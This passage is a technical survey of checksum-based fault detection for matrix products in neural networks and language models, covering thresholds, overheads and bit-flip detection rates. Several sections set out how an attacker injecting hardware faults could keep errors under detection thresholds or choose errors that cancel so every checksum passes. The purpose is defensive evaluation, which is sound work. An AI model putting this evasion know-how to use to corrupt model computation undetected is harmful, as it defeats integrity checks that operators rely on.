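Suppose a fault adds 8 to the entry 22, making it 30. Row 1 now adds up to 49 instead of 41, and column 2 to 80 instead of 72. The other row and column still match their checksums. The error must be where the failed row and column cross, and the residual of 8 is its size. Subtracting 8 from 30 restores the 22. With floating-point numbers, rounding alone produces small residuals, so the program reports a fault only when a residual exceeds a detection threshold.

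Two errors can make the location ambiguous. If faults add 8 to both 19 and 50, both row checksums and both column checksums are off by 8, as they would be if the faults had hit 22 and 43. A second checksum that multiplies each row by its position removes the ambiguity. In the example, the weighted column sums of A are 1×1 + 2×3 = 7 and 1×2 + 2×4 = 10, and multiplying them by B predicts 105 and 122. An error of size δ in row r produces a residual of δ in the plain checksum and r×δ in the weighted one, so dividing the weighted residual by the plain one gives the row. Column 1 has plain and weighted residuals of 8 and 8, so its error is in row 1. Column 2 has residuals of 8 and 16, so its error is in row 2.

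In *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025), Shi, Jiang and colleagues attach a plain and a weighted checksum to both matrices and prove that this corrects any set of errors confined to two rows and two columns of C. If a column contains errors e₁ and e₂ in rows s₁ and s₂, its two residuals, R₁ and R₂, determine both errors through the equations e₁ + e₂ = R₁ and s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ = R₂. When at least three rows and at least three columns contain errors, the program has to repeat the multiplication.

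More checksums can correct more errors. Bosilca, Delmas and colleagues (2008), in *Algorithmic Based Fault Tolerance Applied to High Performance Computing*, used the method to rebuild the data of crashed processors. With f differently weighted checksums, a program can recover f missing values, provided every choice of f columns from the table of weights forms an invertible matrix. This requires knowing which values are missing, which is clear when a processor crashes but not when a number is silently corrupted.

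Correction is much less useful against an attacker than against chance errors. Designers usually assume one error per check, but a single electromagnetic pulse can corrupt a large share of a memory block. Several errors can also look like one error in a different place, and then the correction damages another entry. Detection only requires one residual above the threshold, so repeating the computation or stopping after a failed check is safer than trying to correct the result.

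### Errors in the inputs

The same checks can detect a corrupted input, but only if the program computed the relevant sums before the fault. Suppose it has already summed the columns of A when a fault changes the 2 in A to a 3. The first row of C becomes 26 and 30, and the column sums become 69 and 80 instead of the predicted 62 and 72, so both column checks fail. The row checks pass because their prediction uses the same corrupted A as the product.

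If the fault had occurred before the column sums of A were computed, those sums would have been 4 and 7, the prediction would have been 69 and 80, and every check would have passed. Shi and colleagues put the fault first, but this must be a slip, because sums computed from a corrupted matrix agree with the corrupted product.

In a neural network, A usually holds the activations and B the weights. The weights are the same for every input, so a developer can compute their row sums once, before deployment, and store them. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) describes this as a way to save time, but it also helps against persistent faults. If someone later flips a bit of a weight, the product changes while the stored sums do not, so the row check can detect the fault. A program that recomputes the sums from the weights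 in memory at every run loses this protection.

### Checks that only detect, and what they cost

A program that only needs to detect errors can drop half of the scheme. The one-sided form sums only one of the two matrices and multiplies those sums by the full other matrix. In the example, comparing the predicted column sums of 62 and 72 with the actual sums of 62 and 80 shows that column 2 contains an error, but not in which row. The program can save more arithmetic by comparing only the total of all entries, 142, with the predicted total, 134.

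Multiplying two n×n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, counting multiplications and additions. The column check sums each column of A (n² operations), multiplies the row of sums by B (2n²) and sums each column of C (n²). The total is 4n² operations, or 2/n of the number in the product. With n = 4,096, the check adds 0.05% more operations, whereas running the product twice adds 100%.

The matrices in real layers are rarely square. The number of rows of A depends on how many inputs, or words of text, the network processes together. If A has a single row, its column sums are that row, and multiplying them by B repeats the entire product. This happens when a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for one user. A check based on stored row sums of the weights avoids this repetition because it computes only one extra output per row of A.

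### Memory traffic and small batches

Operation counts are also a poor predictor of running time on a graphics processor (GPU), which often waits for data. Kosaian and Rashmi compare two ratios to find out when this happens. A layer's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. The GPU's ratio is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. A layer whose intensity is below the GPU's ratio is limited by memory bandwidth, and some of the arithmetic units sit idle.

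Nvidia's T4, a GPU built for inference, has a ratio of 203 for 16-bit numbers, up from 58 for its predecessor, the P4. Between the two, arithmetic speed grew 5.9-fold and memory speed only 1.7-fold. The layers of ResNet-50 have intensities from 1 to 511 when the network processes one high-definition image at a time, so some are limited by arithmetic and others by memory. Small batches lower the intensity, because the GPU loads all the weights to process only a few inputs. Two recommendation networks had an intensity of 7 with one input at a time and 70 to 109 with 256 inputs.

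Checksums have very low intensity. Adding up a matrix takes one addition per number, so with 16-bit numbers the GPU performs half an operation for each byte it reads. Zhai, Giem and colleagues (2021), in *FT-BLAS*, a fault-tolerant library for matrix arithmetic on ordinary processors, give a formula for the resulting overhead:

overhead = (6 + 2K/K_c) × P_mm / (n × P_mv)

P_mm is the speed at which the processor multiplies two matrices, and P_mv is the much lower speed at which it multiplies a matrix by a vector, as checksums require. K/K_c is the number of times the program verifies the sums during one product. With n = 4,096 and one verification, the overhead would be 0.2% if the two speeds were equal. On recent Intel processors, P_mm can be 35 times P_mv, which raises the overhead to 6.8%.

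Fusion reduces the overhead by computing the sums while the numbers are already in the processor for the main product. On an Intel Skylake processor, this cut the measured overhead from 15.27% to 2.94%.

### Overheads measured on GPUs

Fusion on a GPU also requires choosing which tiles to check, because the GPU splits a large product into tiles of different sizes. Each thread, the smallest unit of parallel work, computes a small tile, and a group of threads called a threadblock computes a larger one. Wu and colleagues estimate that checking a tile of width n increases the arithmetic by a fraction 2/n, which is 25% for a thread's 8×8 tile but only 1.6% for a threadblock's 128×128 tile. Checking the larger tile requires the threads to exchange partial sums, so the researchers merged this exchange with the step that fetches the next block of data.

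They tested 32-bit products and deliberately added errors to the running totals. Their program corrected up to 40 errors in one product, always with at most one error per check. On average, the protected version took 8.89% longer than cuBLAS, Nvidia's library. That comparison partly reflects how well each program suits the matrix shapes, and for some irregular shapes the protected version was faster than cuBLAS. A more informative comparison is between the same program with and without correction, which added 11.31% to the running time on a T4 and between 9 and 10% on an A100, a larger data-centre GPU. A version that only detects errors added close to 1%, because it uses far fewer registers.

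| Implementation | Hardware | Capability | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, separate checksums | Intel Skylake, 64-bit numbers | Corrects | 15.27% |
| Zhai and colleagues, fused | Intel Skylake, 64-bit numbers | Corrects | 2.94% |
| Wu and colleagues, fused | T4, 32-bit numbers | Corrects | 11.31% |
| Wu and colleagues, fused | A100, 32-bit numbers | Corrects | 9.4 to 9.9% |
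| Shi and colleagues, one error | V100 | Corrects | 18 to 29% |
| Shi and colleagues, two errors | V100 | Corrects | 24 to 37% |
| Bosilca and colleagues | 484 processors in a cluster | Rebuilds data after a crash | Under 12% |

The rows differ in matrix size, baseline and number of errors, so they give only a rough range. Shi and colleagues multiplied a 1,024×4,096 matrix by a 4,096×1,024 matrix and found that, for single errors, their weighted scheme had about the same overhead as plain checksums.

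Kosaian and Rashmi reached a different conclusion about tile size. For layers limited by memory traffic, they let each thread check its own small tile, using numbers it has already loaded. This takes more arithmetic but adds no memory traffic. A one-sided check worked best within each thread, because it puts most of the extra work on the GPU's specialized matrix units, which these layers leave idle, and less on the general-purpose units, which are busy with addresses and loop counters. The two results are compatible, since Wu and colleagues mostly measured large 32-bit products, which are limited by arithmetic.

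Before deployment, Kosaian and Rashmi's system times both kinds of check on every layer and keeps the faster one for each. Across 14 networks on a T4, this reduced the overhead by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3 compared with using whole-matrix checks in every layer. But the per-thread check recomputes the weight sums from the weights it has just loaded, so it cannot detect a flipped bit in a weight. Kosaian and Rashmi assume that error-correcting memory handles such faults. If that is doubtful, the operator should either check the weights separately or use stored sums, which take more time.

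### Convolutions

The same algebra applies to a convolutional layer once the program writes it as a matrix product. Each row of A contains the patch of the input that the filters cover at one position, and each column of B contains the weights of one filter. Each row of C holds the outputs of all filters at one position, and each column holds one output channel.

The running example can be written as a small convolution. The input is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, and two filters with weights (5, 7) and (6, 8) move along it two steps at a time, so the patches are (1, 2) and (3, 4). The first filter produces 19 and 43, and the second produces 22 and 50. Adding the filters gives a check filter with weights (11, 15), which produces 41 and 93. At each position, the check filter's output must equal the sum of the other two filters' outputs.

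In a layer with 64 filters, the check filter adds 1/64, or 1.6%, to the number of multiplications. If the developer computed the check filter before deployment, it can also detect a flipped weight. The check can then fail at every position where the input to that weight is not zero.

A check that compares the sums before the program adds the biases will miss flipped bias bits, which cause most of CoarseHammer's damage in convolutional networks. Treating each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1 includes the biases in the stored row sums, so the check covers them too.

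### Attention

Language models rely on attention, an operation that lets each token draw on information from other tokens. The model computes three vectors for each token, called its query, key and value, and stacks them into matrices Q, K and V. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying these by V gives a weighted average of the values:

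attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ)V

Earlier methods checked attention's two matrix products separately. This fits poorly with FlashAttention, a widely used method that computes attention in one fused loop to reduce memory traffic and never writes out the full matrix of scores. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) derives a single checksum for the loop by treating softmax(QKᵀ) as A and V as B. For each query, the sum of the output's entries must equal the average of V's row sums, weighted by that query's softmax weights.

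The loop goes through the keys one at a time and keeps a few running quantities for each query. At key i it performs these steps:

1. It computes the score sᵢ, the product of the query and the key, and updates the largest score so far, mᵢ. Subtracting this maximum keeps the exponentials from overflowing.
2. It updates the denominator of the softmax: ℓᵢ = ℓᵢ₋₁ × e^(mᵢ₋₁ − mᵢ) + e^(sᵢ − mᵢ).
3. It updates the output vector with the value vᵢ: oᵢ = oᵢ₋₁ × e^(mᵢ₋₁ − mᵢ) + vᵢ × e^(sᵢ − mᵢ).
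4. It updates the checksum in the same way, with the sum of the entries of vᵢ in place of vᵢ itself: cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ × e^(mᵢ₋₁ − mᵢ) + sum(vᵢ) × e^(sᵢ − mᵢ).

After the last key, the program divides both the output and the checksum by ℓ. The entries of the output must add up to the checksum. In effect, V gains one extra column that holds its row sums, and the loop processes this column like any other.

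Suppose V is the matrix B from the running example and the softmax gives the two tokens weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The output entries are (5 + 21)/4 = 6.5 and (6 + 24)/4 = 7.5, which add up to 14. The row sums of V are 11 and 15, and their weighted average is also (11 + 45)/4 = 14. If a fault changes 7.5 to 9, the output entries add up to 15.5, which no longer matches.

But if a fault changes a score so that both weights become 1/2, the output becomes 6 and 7, which add up to 13, and the checksum becomes (11 + 15)/2 = 13. The check passes although the output is wrong, because both sides use the same weights. It also misses a wrong denominator, which scales both sides equally. The checksum therefore verifies the averaging of the values but not the softmax that produced the weights. A separate check on QKᵀ can cover the scores, but not the exponentials or the denominator.

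Titopoulos and colleagues simulated random bit flips in the registers of a chip design for attention, using sequences of 256 tokens. Their check detected 96.94 to 98.87% of the flips, another 0.62 to 2.66% caused false alarms, and at most 0.51% went undetected. This high detection rate is consistent with the example because random flips presumably hit the output far more often than the score or the denominator. Each query has an output vector of 64 to 256 numbers but only one current score and one denominator. An attacker who can choose the register would prefer one of those two.

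The checking circuits added 4.55% to the chip's area and 1.53% to its power consumption on average. These figures don't directly measure running time on an existing GPU. A programmer could add the extra column in software to the 64 to 256 columns that V already has.

### Softmax, normalization and activation functions

Checksums work on matrix products because matrix multiplication is linear, so adding before the operation gives the same result as adding after it. ReLU is not linear. Adding 3 and −2 and then applying ReLU gives 1, but applying ReLU to each number and then adding gives 3. Softmax, max pooling, and the normalization steps that rescale a layer's values are not linear either.

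According to Kosaian and Rashmi, existing systems compute these operations twice. This is practical because the operations take little arithmetic and spend most of their time waiting for memory. Zhai and colleagues measured the slowdown for one such operation, multiplying a long vector by a constant. Plain duplication slowed it by 50.8%. Using vector instructions reduced the slowdown to 5.2%. Comparing results in groups then reduced it to 2.7%, rearranging the instructions to 0.67%, and fetching data in advance to 0.36%. But like repeated inference, this duplication does not detect a value that was already wrong in memory.

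Without duplication, the checksums can miss a fault that occurs between layers. In the fused procedure that Kosaian and Rashmi describe, the GPU computes a layer's product, adds up its entries, applies the activation function and then computes the sums for the next layer. If a fault corrupts a value during the activation function, the next layer's sums include the error, so that layer's check passes. Each layer's check also runs while the next layer is computing, so a program should wait for every check to finish before it acts on the network's answer.

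### Protecting only some layers of a language model

Adding checks to every matrix product takes considerable programming effort and slows language models whose speed is already limited by memory access. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) asked whether checking a few layers is enough. They flipped single random bits in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, running in 16-bit precision on 40 GB A100 GPUs.

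The damage depended on the shape of the layer. Each block of these models contains a layer that expands the vector for each token and a later one that shrinks it. Faults did the least harm in the expanding layer and the most in the shrinking layer of the last block, where they lowered Phi's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions from 84.00% to 76.78%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion spreads an error over many numbers, while reduction concentrates it. They therefore protect only the layers that shrink the vector or keep its size, using a one-sided check that adds up the activations.

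These layers account for 30.56% of the matrix-product work in Phi, 30.57% in DeepSeek and 32.14% in Gemma. Huang and colleagues report that the checks prevent between 80.04% (Gemma on programming tasks) and 90.31% (Phi on school mathematics) of the accuracy loss. They call this share coverage, but it is not the share of harmful faults that the checks detect.

Both sets of figures should be read with caution. The overhead is a count of operations, not a measured time, and it compares selective protection with checks on every layer, so it does not show how much either method slows the model down. When the model generates one token at a time for a single user, this kind of check repeats the matrix product, as explained above.

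If the coverage for Phi refers to faults in computation, it describes protection against a very small loss. In the study's main experiments, such faults lowered Phi's mathematics score by at most 0.13 percentage points, so preventing 90% of that loss would change few answers. The check cannot detect weight faults that occur before the multiplication, because it computes the predicted checksum from the same faulty weights.

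An attacker who can choose where a fault lands can avoid the checks by targeting the other layers, which do more than two thirds of the computation. The damage also depends on which bit is flipped. In Phi, flips of the top exponent bit reduced accuracy on the reading questions to 62.79%, while flips at every other bit position left it above 80%. The expanding layers did well on average over random bits, but Huang and colleagues did not test them against repeated flips of the most damaging bit.

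## Rounding error and the errors a checksum misses

An attacker can try to evade a floating-point checksum by keeping errors below its detection threshold. Integer checksums do not have this weakness.

### Exact and rounded sums

An int8 network multiplies small integers and adds the products in 32-bit accumulators. No step rounds, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. The sum of a row of 4,096 large entries can overflow 32 bits, but the observed and predicted sums then wrap around in the same way and still agree. The threshold can therefore be zero, and the check detects any single entry that is wrong when the program adds up the row, even if only its lowest bit is wrong.

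Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the eight exponent bits of float32 but only seven fraction bits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A product and its checksum add the same terms in different orders, so they usually differ slightly.

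### The classical threshold

Numerical analysts have a bound for the rounding error in a sum of K products. Let u be the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of a single rounding. If Ku is at most 0.01, the error is no more than 1.01 × Ku times the sum of the products' absolute values. Smith and van de Geijn turned this into a detection rule in 2015. With e a column of ones, the program reports a fault if

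max |Ce − A(Be)| > K × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

The left side is the largest row residual. K is the inner dimension, the number of products summed to get each entry of C. ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ is the same for B.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives Ku for K = 4,096, a common size in language models, as about 0.0005 in float32, 4 in float16 and 32 in bfloat16. Here u is the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number, which is twice the strict unit roundoff. Even if the values are halved, only float32 meets the condition.

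A correct row sum can never exceed ‖A‖ × ‖B‖, so with a factor of 32 the program would accept residuals 32 times as large as the largest possible checksum. It would raise no alarm even if a fault set the whole product to zero. Yet when Ma and colleagues tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines. Fault-free residuals should hardly ever exceed such a loose limit, so their program may have calculated the limit differently or lost precision during the computation.

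The classical bound assumes the largest possible rounding error at every step. In practice, many rounding errors cancel, and modern accelerators multiply bfloat16 numbers but add the products in float32, rounding to bfloat16 only once at the end. In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) measured the relative difference between the two sums on such hardware. In bfloat16, it stayed at about twice the unit roundoff regardless of matrix size.

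### Thresholds from the statistics of the matrices

V-ABFT uses this measurement to compute a separate threshold for each row of A:

T = ε × [ N|μ| Σ|μₖ| + c√(Nμ² Σσₖ² + N²σ² Σμₖ²) + c√N σ √(Σσₖ²) ]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the row of A, μₖ and σₖ are those of row k of B, N is the number of columns of B, and the sums run over all K rows of B. The first term is what the checksum's size would be if every number equaled its row's mean. The other two allow for random variation around the means, with c = 2.5 as a safety factor. To save time, the program replaces each σ² with an upper limit, (max − mean) × (mean − min), which it can compute in one pass over the data.

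The factor ε is the relative rounding error of the hardware. An engineer measures it once by running about 100,000 fault-free multiplications of random positive matrices, taking the largest relative difference and adding a 20% margin. For bfloat16, Gao and colleagues recommend 0.008 on Nvidia's H100 and on the Ascend 910B, a Chinese AI chip.

There were no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration, or on data from three real models. With 95% confidence, 100,000 trials without a false alarm show only that fewer than 3 in 100,000 matrix products cause one. LLaMA-7B computes 224 of these products for each token, seven in each of its 32 blocks, so the trials cannot rule out a false alarm every 150 tokens.

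The thresholds are tighter than earlier ones but still loose. In bfloat16 they were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for the older A-ABFT method. In the largest of these tests, which multiplied two 2,048×2,048 matrices with entries between 0 and 1, the rounding error was 56 and the threshold was 8,860. A correct entry in that product is about 512, so a fault could add 17 times the correct value to one entry without raising an alarm.

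V-ABFT caught every flip of the top four exponent bits. Flipping the third-lowest exponent bit makes an entry 16 times larger or smaller, but V-ABFT caught none of these flips in products of 4,096×4,096 matrices with normally distributed entries. Gao and colleagues did not test flips of the fraction bits.

They also describe a check about a thousand times finer, in which the program verifies the sums in the float32 accumulators before rounding the output to 16 bits. This requires changing the matrix multiplication code. It also leaves the final rounding and the write to memory unchecked, so a fault there would need another defence.

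### A threshold fitted to clean runs

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, a preprint from October 2026, measured the distribution of clean residuals directly. The check compares each row of a bfloat16 product with its predicted sum, using 64-bit arithmetic for the comparison, and divides the difference by the sum the row would have if all the products were positive:

rᵢ = |(Ce)ᵢ − (A(Be))ᵢ| / (|A||B|e)ᵢ

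Khosla multiplied 20,000 pairs of random 4,096×4,096 matrices on a Tesla T4 without injecting faults, which gave about 80 million row residuals. The target was one false positive per million products. Each product has 4,096 rows, so a single row may raise a false alarm only about 2.4 times in ten billion. This is too rare to observe in a practical experiment, so Khosla fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest 1% of the residuals and extrapolated. This gave a threshold of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶, and a second fit to the largest 0.1% gave 3.34 × 10⁻⁶. At the target rate, a model with 224 products per token would still raise a false alarm about every 4,500 tokens.

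Khosla then flipped bits in finished products, with 200 runs for each case.

| Flipped bits | Caught with one flip | Caught with four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 166 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Lower four exponent bits | 138 of 200 | 196 of 200 |
| Sign bit | 156 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Upper four fraction bits | 10 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Lower three fraction bits | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

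The check detected 304 of 400 single exponent flips (76%), short of the 90% goal Khosla set before collecting data. It detected none of the 600 runs with one, two or four flips in the lower fraction bits, where each flip changes an entry by about 0.4 to 3%.

The checksum misses some flips in the upper exponent bits because a flip from 1 to 0 shrinks an entry almost to nothing, which causes an error only as large as the entry was. For these matrices, the threshold corresponds to an error of about 13 in a row sum, while the entries have a standard deviation of about 21. Setting one entry to zero should therefore go unnoticed a little under half the time. A sign flip causes an error twice as large as the entry and should go unnoticed about 24% of the time, close to the 22% in the table.

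Faults were no harder to detect in longer sums, contrary to Khosla's expectation. The check caught 73 to 81% of single sign flips for sum lengths K from 512 to 8,192, with no trend. The error that the threshold allows and the typical size of an entry both grow with the square root of K, so their ratio stays the same.

The preprint also reports two mistakes that other programmers could easily make. An early version added up all the rows and compared only the two totals, which is the kind of checksum that requires the least computation. It missed all 1,800 sign and fraction flips and more than half of the single exponent flips. The second mistake was in the analysis code, which tested only whether the residual was greater than the threshold. That comparison is false when the residual is NaN, so some of the most severe faults counted as undetected, which lowered some detection rates by up to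 14 percentage points. A deployed check must raise an alarm for any non-finite residual, or an attacker could get past it by producing a NaN.

The work is careful, but it has a single author and covers one GPU model. The matrices held random numbers rather than the weights and activations of a real network, which are distributed less evenly. Khosla injected faults only into the finished output, not into the inputs, accumulators or instructions. The threshold also depends on extrapolating far beyond the data, and Khosla warns against using it on other hardware.

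### Faults on real production machines

Ma and colleagues tested the classical check on real faults, using 15 machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service because they produced silent errors. On each machine they trained a language model in float32 with a checksum on every linear layer. The checksums raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the other 14.

They suggest three explanations. The errors may have been too small to cross the threshold, they may have occurred outside the matrix products, or the extra work of the check may have reduced the load on the chips and so lowered the fault rate. For the first, they estimate the effect of the errors on a machine where 0.5% of the attention outputs were wrong, some by a factor of over 1,000. Even if all these errors fell in one row, that row's sum would change only about fivefold, which they consider unlikely to trigger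 an alarm.

Some of the machines may also have produced no errors during the test. In a separate bfloat16 experiment, which compared layer outputs with those of healthy machines, three of the 15 produced no wrong values.

Khosla presents this result as compatible with the bfloat16 calibration. Both point to weaknesses in checksums, but Ma and colleagues used a much looser threshold. The float32 rule, applied to Khosla's matrices, would allow an error of about 2,200 in a row sum, over 150 times what the calibrated threshold allows. A tighter threshold might have caught more of the faulty machines. The test does show that the textbook rule detects real hardware faults poorly, even in the format where its mathematics is valid.

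### Thresholds based on what the model tolerates

Other designers set the threshold by how much an error harms the model's accuracy. ApproxABFT (Xue and colleagues, 2023), a checksum method for vision transformers, adds up the deviations over the whole matrix product and repeats the computation only if the total is large. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that the total cannot distinguish one large error from many small ones, which can affect a model very differently.

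Their own method is a chip design, but its decision rule could also run in software:

1. The checker computes a residual for each column of the product and adds up the residuals to get a total D.
2. It sets a size limit, b − (a − 1) × log₂ D, and counts the columns whose residuals exceed it.
3. If the count is above a second limit, it repeats the multiplication.

Xie and colleagues fitted a, b and the second limit by injecting errors into language models. They accepted a 0.5% loss in accuracy or a 0.3 rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

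The method works on products of int8 numbers, where an exact check is possible. Xie and colleagues tolerate errors to save energy, because a chip running at low voltage makes frequent timing errors and repeating every affected product takes a lot of energy. In one test, they protected the layer that computes the keys in OPT-1.3B, a small language model, at 0.72 volts instead of the usual 0.9. Perplexity rose by 0.29, compared with 18.54 without protection, and the method used 23% less energy than earlier methods.

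Their experiments also show that large errors matter most in layers that feed into a normalization step. One huge error there distorts the mean and spread that the step uses, which changes every value. The other layers tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones.

This rule is too permissive against an attacker. In the tolerant layers, ReaLM ignores errors of any size if they affect few enough columns, and an attacker can choose the columns. An operator of an int8 network who expects deliberate faults should keep the exact check.

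### Norm bounds in place of checksums

Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, tested a cheaper check that needs no checksums. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits each entry of a product by the lengths of the row and column that produce it:

|cᵢⱼ| ≤ length of row i of A × length of column j of B

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example from the previous section, row (1, 2) has length 2.24 and column (6, 8) has length 10, so their dot product cannot exceed 22.4. The correct entry is 22, and a fault that changed it to 30 would exceed this bound.

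To save memory, the program in the experiments used one bound for the whole matrix, the largest row length times the largest column length. In the example this is 5 × 10 = 50, so the faulty 30 would pass. The check resembles clipping, except that the program computes its limit from the matrices. The limit becomes looser as the vectors gain more entries, because vectors with many entries rarely point in the same direction. For Khosla's matrices, the limit is about 65 times the size of a typical entry.

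Even so, Altenbernd and colleagues found that the bound retained 99% of V-ABFT's detection capability against random bit flips in four ordinary language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and neither method raised a false alarm. They suspect that V-ABFT's thresholds are just as loose for these layers, which is plausible given how far those thresholds exceed the actual rounding error. The bound added less than 5% to the running time, compared with 6 to 13% for the checksum.

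The bound did much worse in Mixtral-8x7B, a model that sends each token to a few of its eight specialized subnetworks. The layer that chooses the subnetworks produces only eight scores per token, and a small error can change the order of these scores. In this layer, the bound had 55% of V-ABFT's detection capability.

### The attacker's error budget

An attacker can introduce errors below the detection threshold without raising an alarm. The formulas allow a rough comparison of how much error different thresholds permit in one entry of a product of two 4,096×4,096 matrices with entries spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in Khosla's test. A correct entry in the product has a standard deviation of about 21.

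| Check | Error in one entry that raises no alarm | Relative to a typical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Classical rule, float32 | about 2,200 | 100 times |
| Cauchy–Schwarz, one bound for the matrix | about 1,400 | 65 times |
| V-ABFT, bfloat16 | about 140 | 6 times |
| Calibrated threshold of Khosla, bfloat16 | about 13 | 0.6 times |

For checksums, the budget applies to each row of each product, so an attacker who can cause many faults can use it again in every layer and for every token. Several errors in one row can also be larger than the table suggests and still go undetected if they have opposite signs and partly cancel in the sum.

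An attacker needs only some control over the fault's value to use the budget. An attacker who knows the activations can look for a bit flip that fits the budget, such as one in the sign bit of a small entry. Under the looser thresholds, even flips that make an entry several times larger can fit.

### Whether errors this small can change an answer

In the last layer of a classifier, a fault causes a wrong class to be picked if it raises that class's score by more than the gap between it and the top score. In a row of 4,096 random entries like Khosla's, the largest exceeds the second largest by only about 6 on average, so an error of 13 would usually be enough to swap them. The gap is often larger in trained networks. An operator can see how many answers are at risk by comparing the threshold with the gaps between the network's top two scores on normal inputs.

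The best evidence for earlier layers comes from Altenbernd and colleagues, who ran each ordinary language model on 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 reading questions. In each run they flipped one bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 outputs of a random linear layer and compared the generated text with that of a fault-free run. Most faults did not change the text, but some that both checks missed did, including flips of low-order fraction bits.

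One reason is that a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them for every later token, so a single error can influence the rest of the answer. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned this storage off, fewer faults changed the text.

These results show that errors below the threshold can change an output. They don't show that the output gets worse, because any difference in the text counted as a change, even a harmless rewording. When two possible next words have almost the same score, a tiny error can change which one the model outputs.

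Evidence from training is mixed. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on each faulty machine for six question-answering tasks. The resulting models usually scored about as well as those from healthy machines, but on one machine accuracy fell to zero on two of the tasks. In a separate experiment at a different precision, the checksums had raised few or no alarms on that machine. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) also reports that silent errors can act like harmless noise or seriously disrupt training. However, training carries errors forward from step to step, so these findings are weak evidence about the effect of a single faulty inference.

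All of these experiments used random or naturally occurring faults. An attacker would instead search for an error that stays within the budget and produces a particular answer. Adversarial examples are images with small, coordinated changes that make a classifier mislabel them. They give reason to expect that such errors exist, since the activations in one layer are the input to the rest of the network. Producing these errors with physical faults is harder, because the attacker may have to change many values precisely.

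A customer who wants to verify results from an untrusted computer faces a similar problem. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that accepts such results if each operation stays within tolerances based on theoretical rounding bounds and measured errors. The paper concludes from an attack study that this kind of verification is robust, but that may not hold for looser tolerances such as V-ABFT's. The missing measurement for fault attacks is how often a bit flip that real hardware allows can stay below the threshold and still produce the answer the attacker wants.

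## Errors chosen to satisfy a checksum, and randomized checks

Even an exact integer checksum accepts some wrong products, because it compares sums, and errors of any size can cancel within a sum. An attacker who knows which sums the program checks can try to inject errors that cancel. A program can counter this by checking sums that the attacker cannot predict.

### Errors that cancel

Adding the error matrix [[8, −8], [−8, 8]] to the product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]] from the earlier example gives [[27, 14], [35, 58]]. All four numbers are wrong, but the rows still add up to 41 and 93 and the columns to 62 and 72, so every check passes.

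Larger matrices leave more room for such errors. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) point out in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* that an n×n product has n² entries but only 2n row and column sums. One of those sums is redundant, because the row sums and the column sums have the same total. The errors that pass therefore form a space of n² − (2n − 1) = (n − 1)² dimensions. For a 2×2 product, this space has one dimension and consists of the multiples of the error matrix above. For a 4,096×4,096 product, it has about 16.8 million dimensions, and there are about 70 trillion ways to choose the two rows and two columns of a four-entry pattern.

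Random errors still almost never pass. If a fault replaced all four entries of the 2×2 product with random 32-bit integers, every sum would match with probability 1 in 2^96. A test with random faults would therefore measure almost 100% coverage, but an attacker who could set the four values freely would never trigger an alarm.

With more checksums, an attacker must corrupt more entries to avoid detection. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that if t entries are wrong, some row or column contains between one and √t of them. With weights taken from an error-correcting code, k sums detect any error in up to k entries of one row or column. Checking k sums for each row and each column therefore detects every error with fewer than (k + 1)² wrong entries.

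| Sums that the program checks | Fewest wrong entries that can pass |
|---|---|
| Total of all entries | 2 |
| Row sums only | 2, in the same row |
| Row and column sums | 4 |
| Plain and position-weighted sums of rows and columns | 9 |
| Ten suitably weighted sums in each direction | 121 |

An example of the nine-entry case is [[1, −2, 1], [−2, 4, −2], [1, −2, 1]], where every row and column sums to zero both with equal weights and with the weights 1, 2 and 3. A fixed set of sums would need n² independent equations to rule out every possible error. Bennett and colleagues show that a natural class of fixed linear checks can't do this faster than the best methods compute the product, at least if each check runs separately.

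### How realistic cancelling faults are

Cancelling faults are hard to produce because the attacker needs several precise changes in the same product. The example takes five bit flips in four numbers, because changing 22 to 14 takes two flips. If only some of the four changes succeed, at least one sum is wrong and the program raises an alarm.

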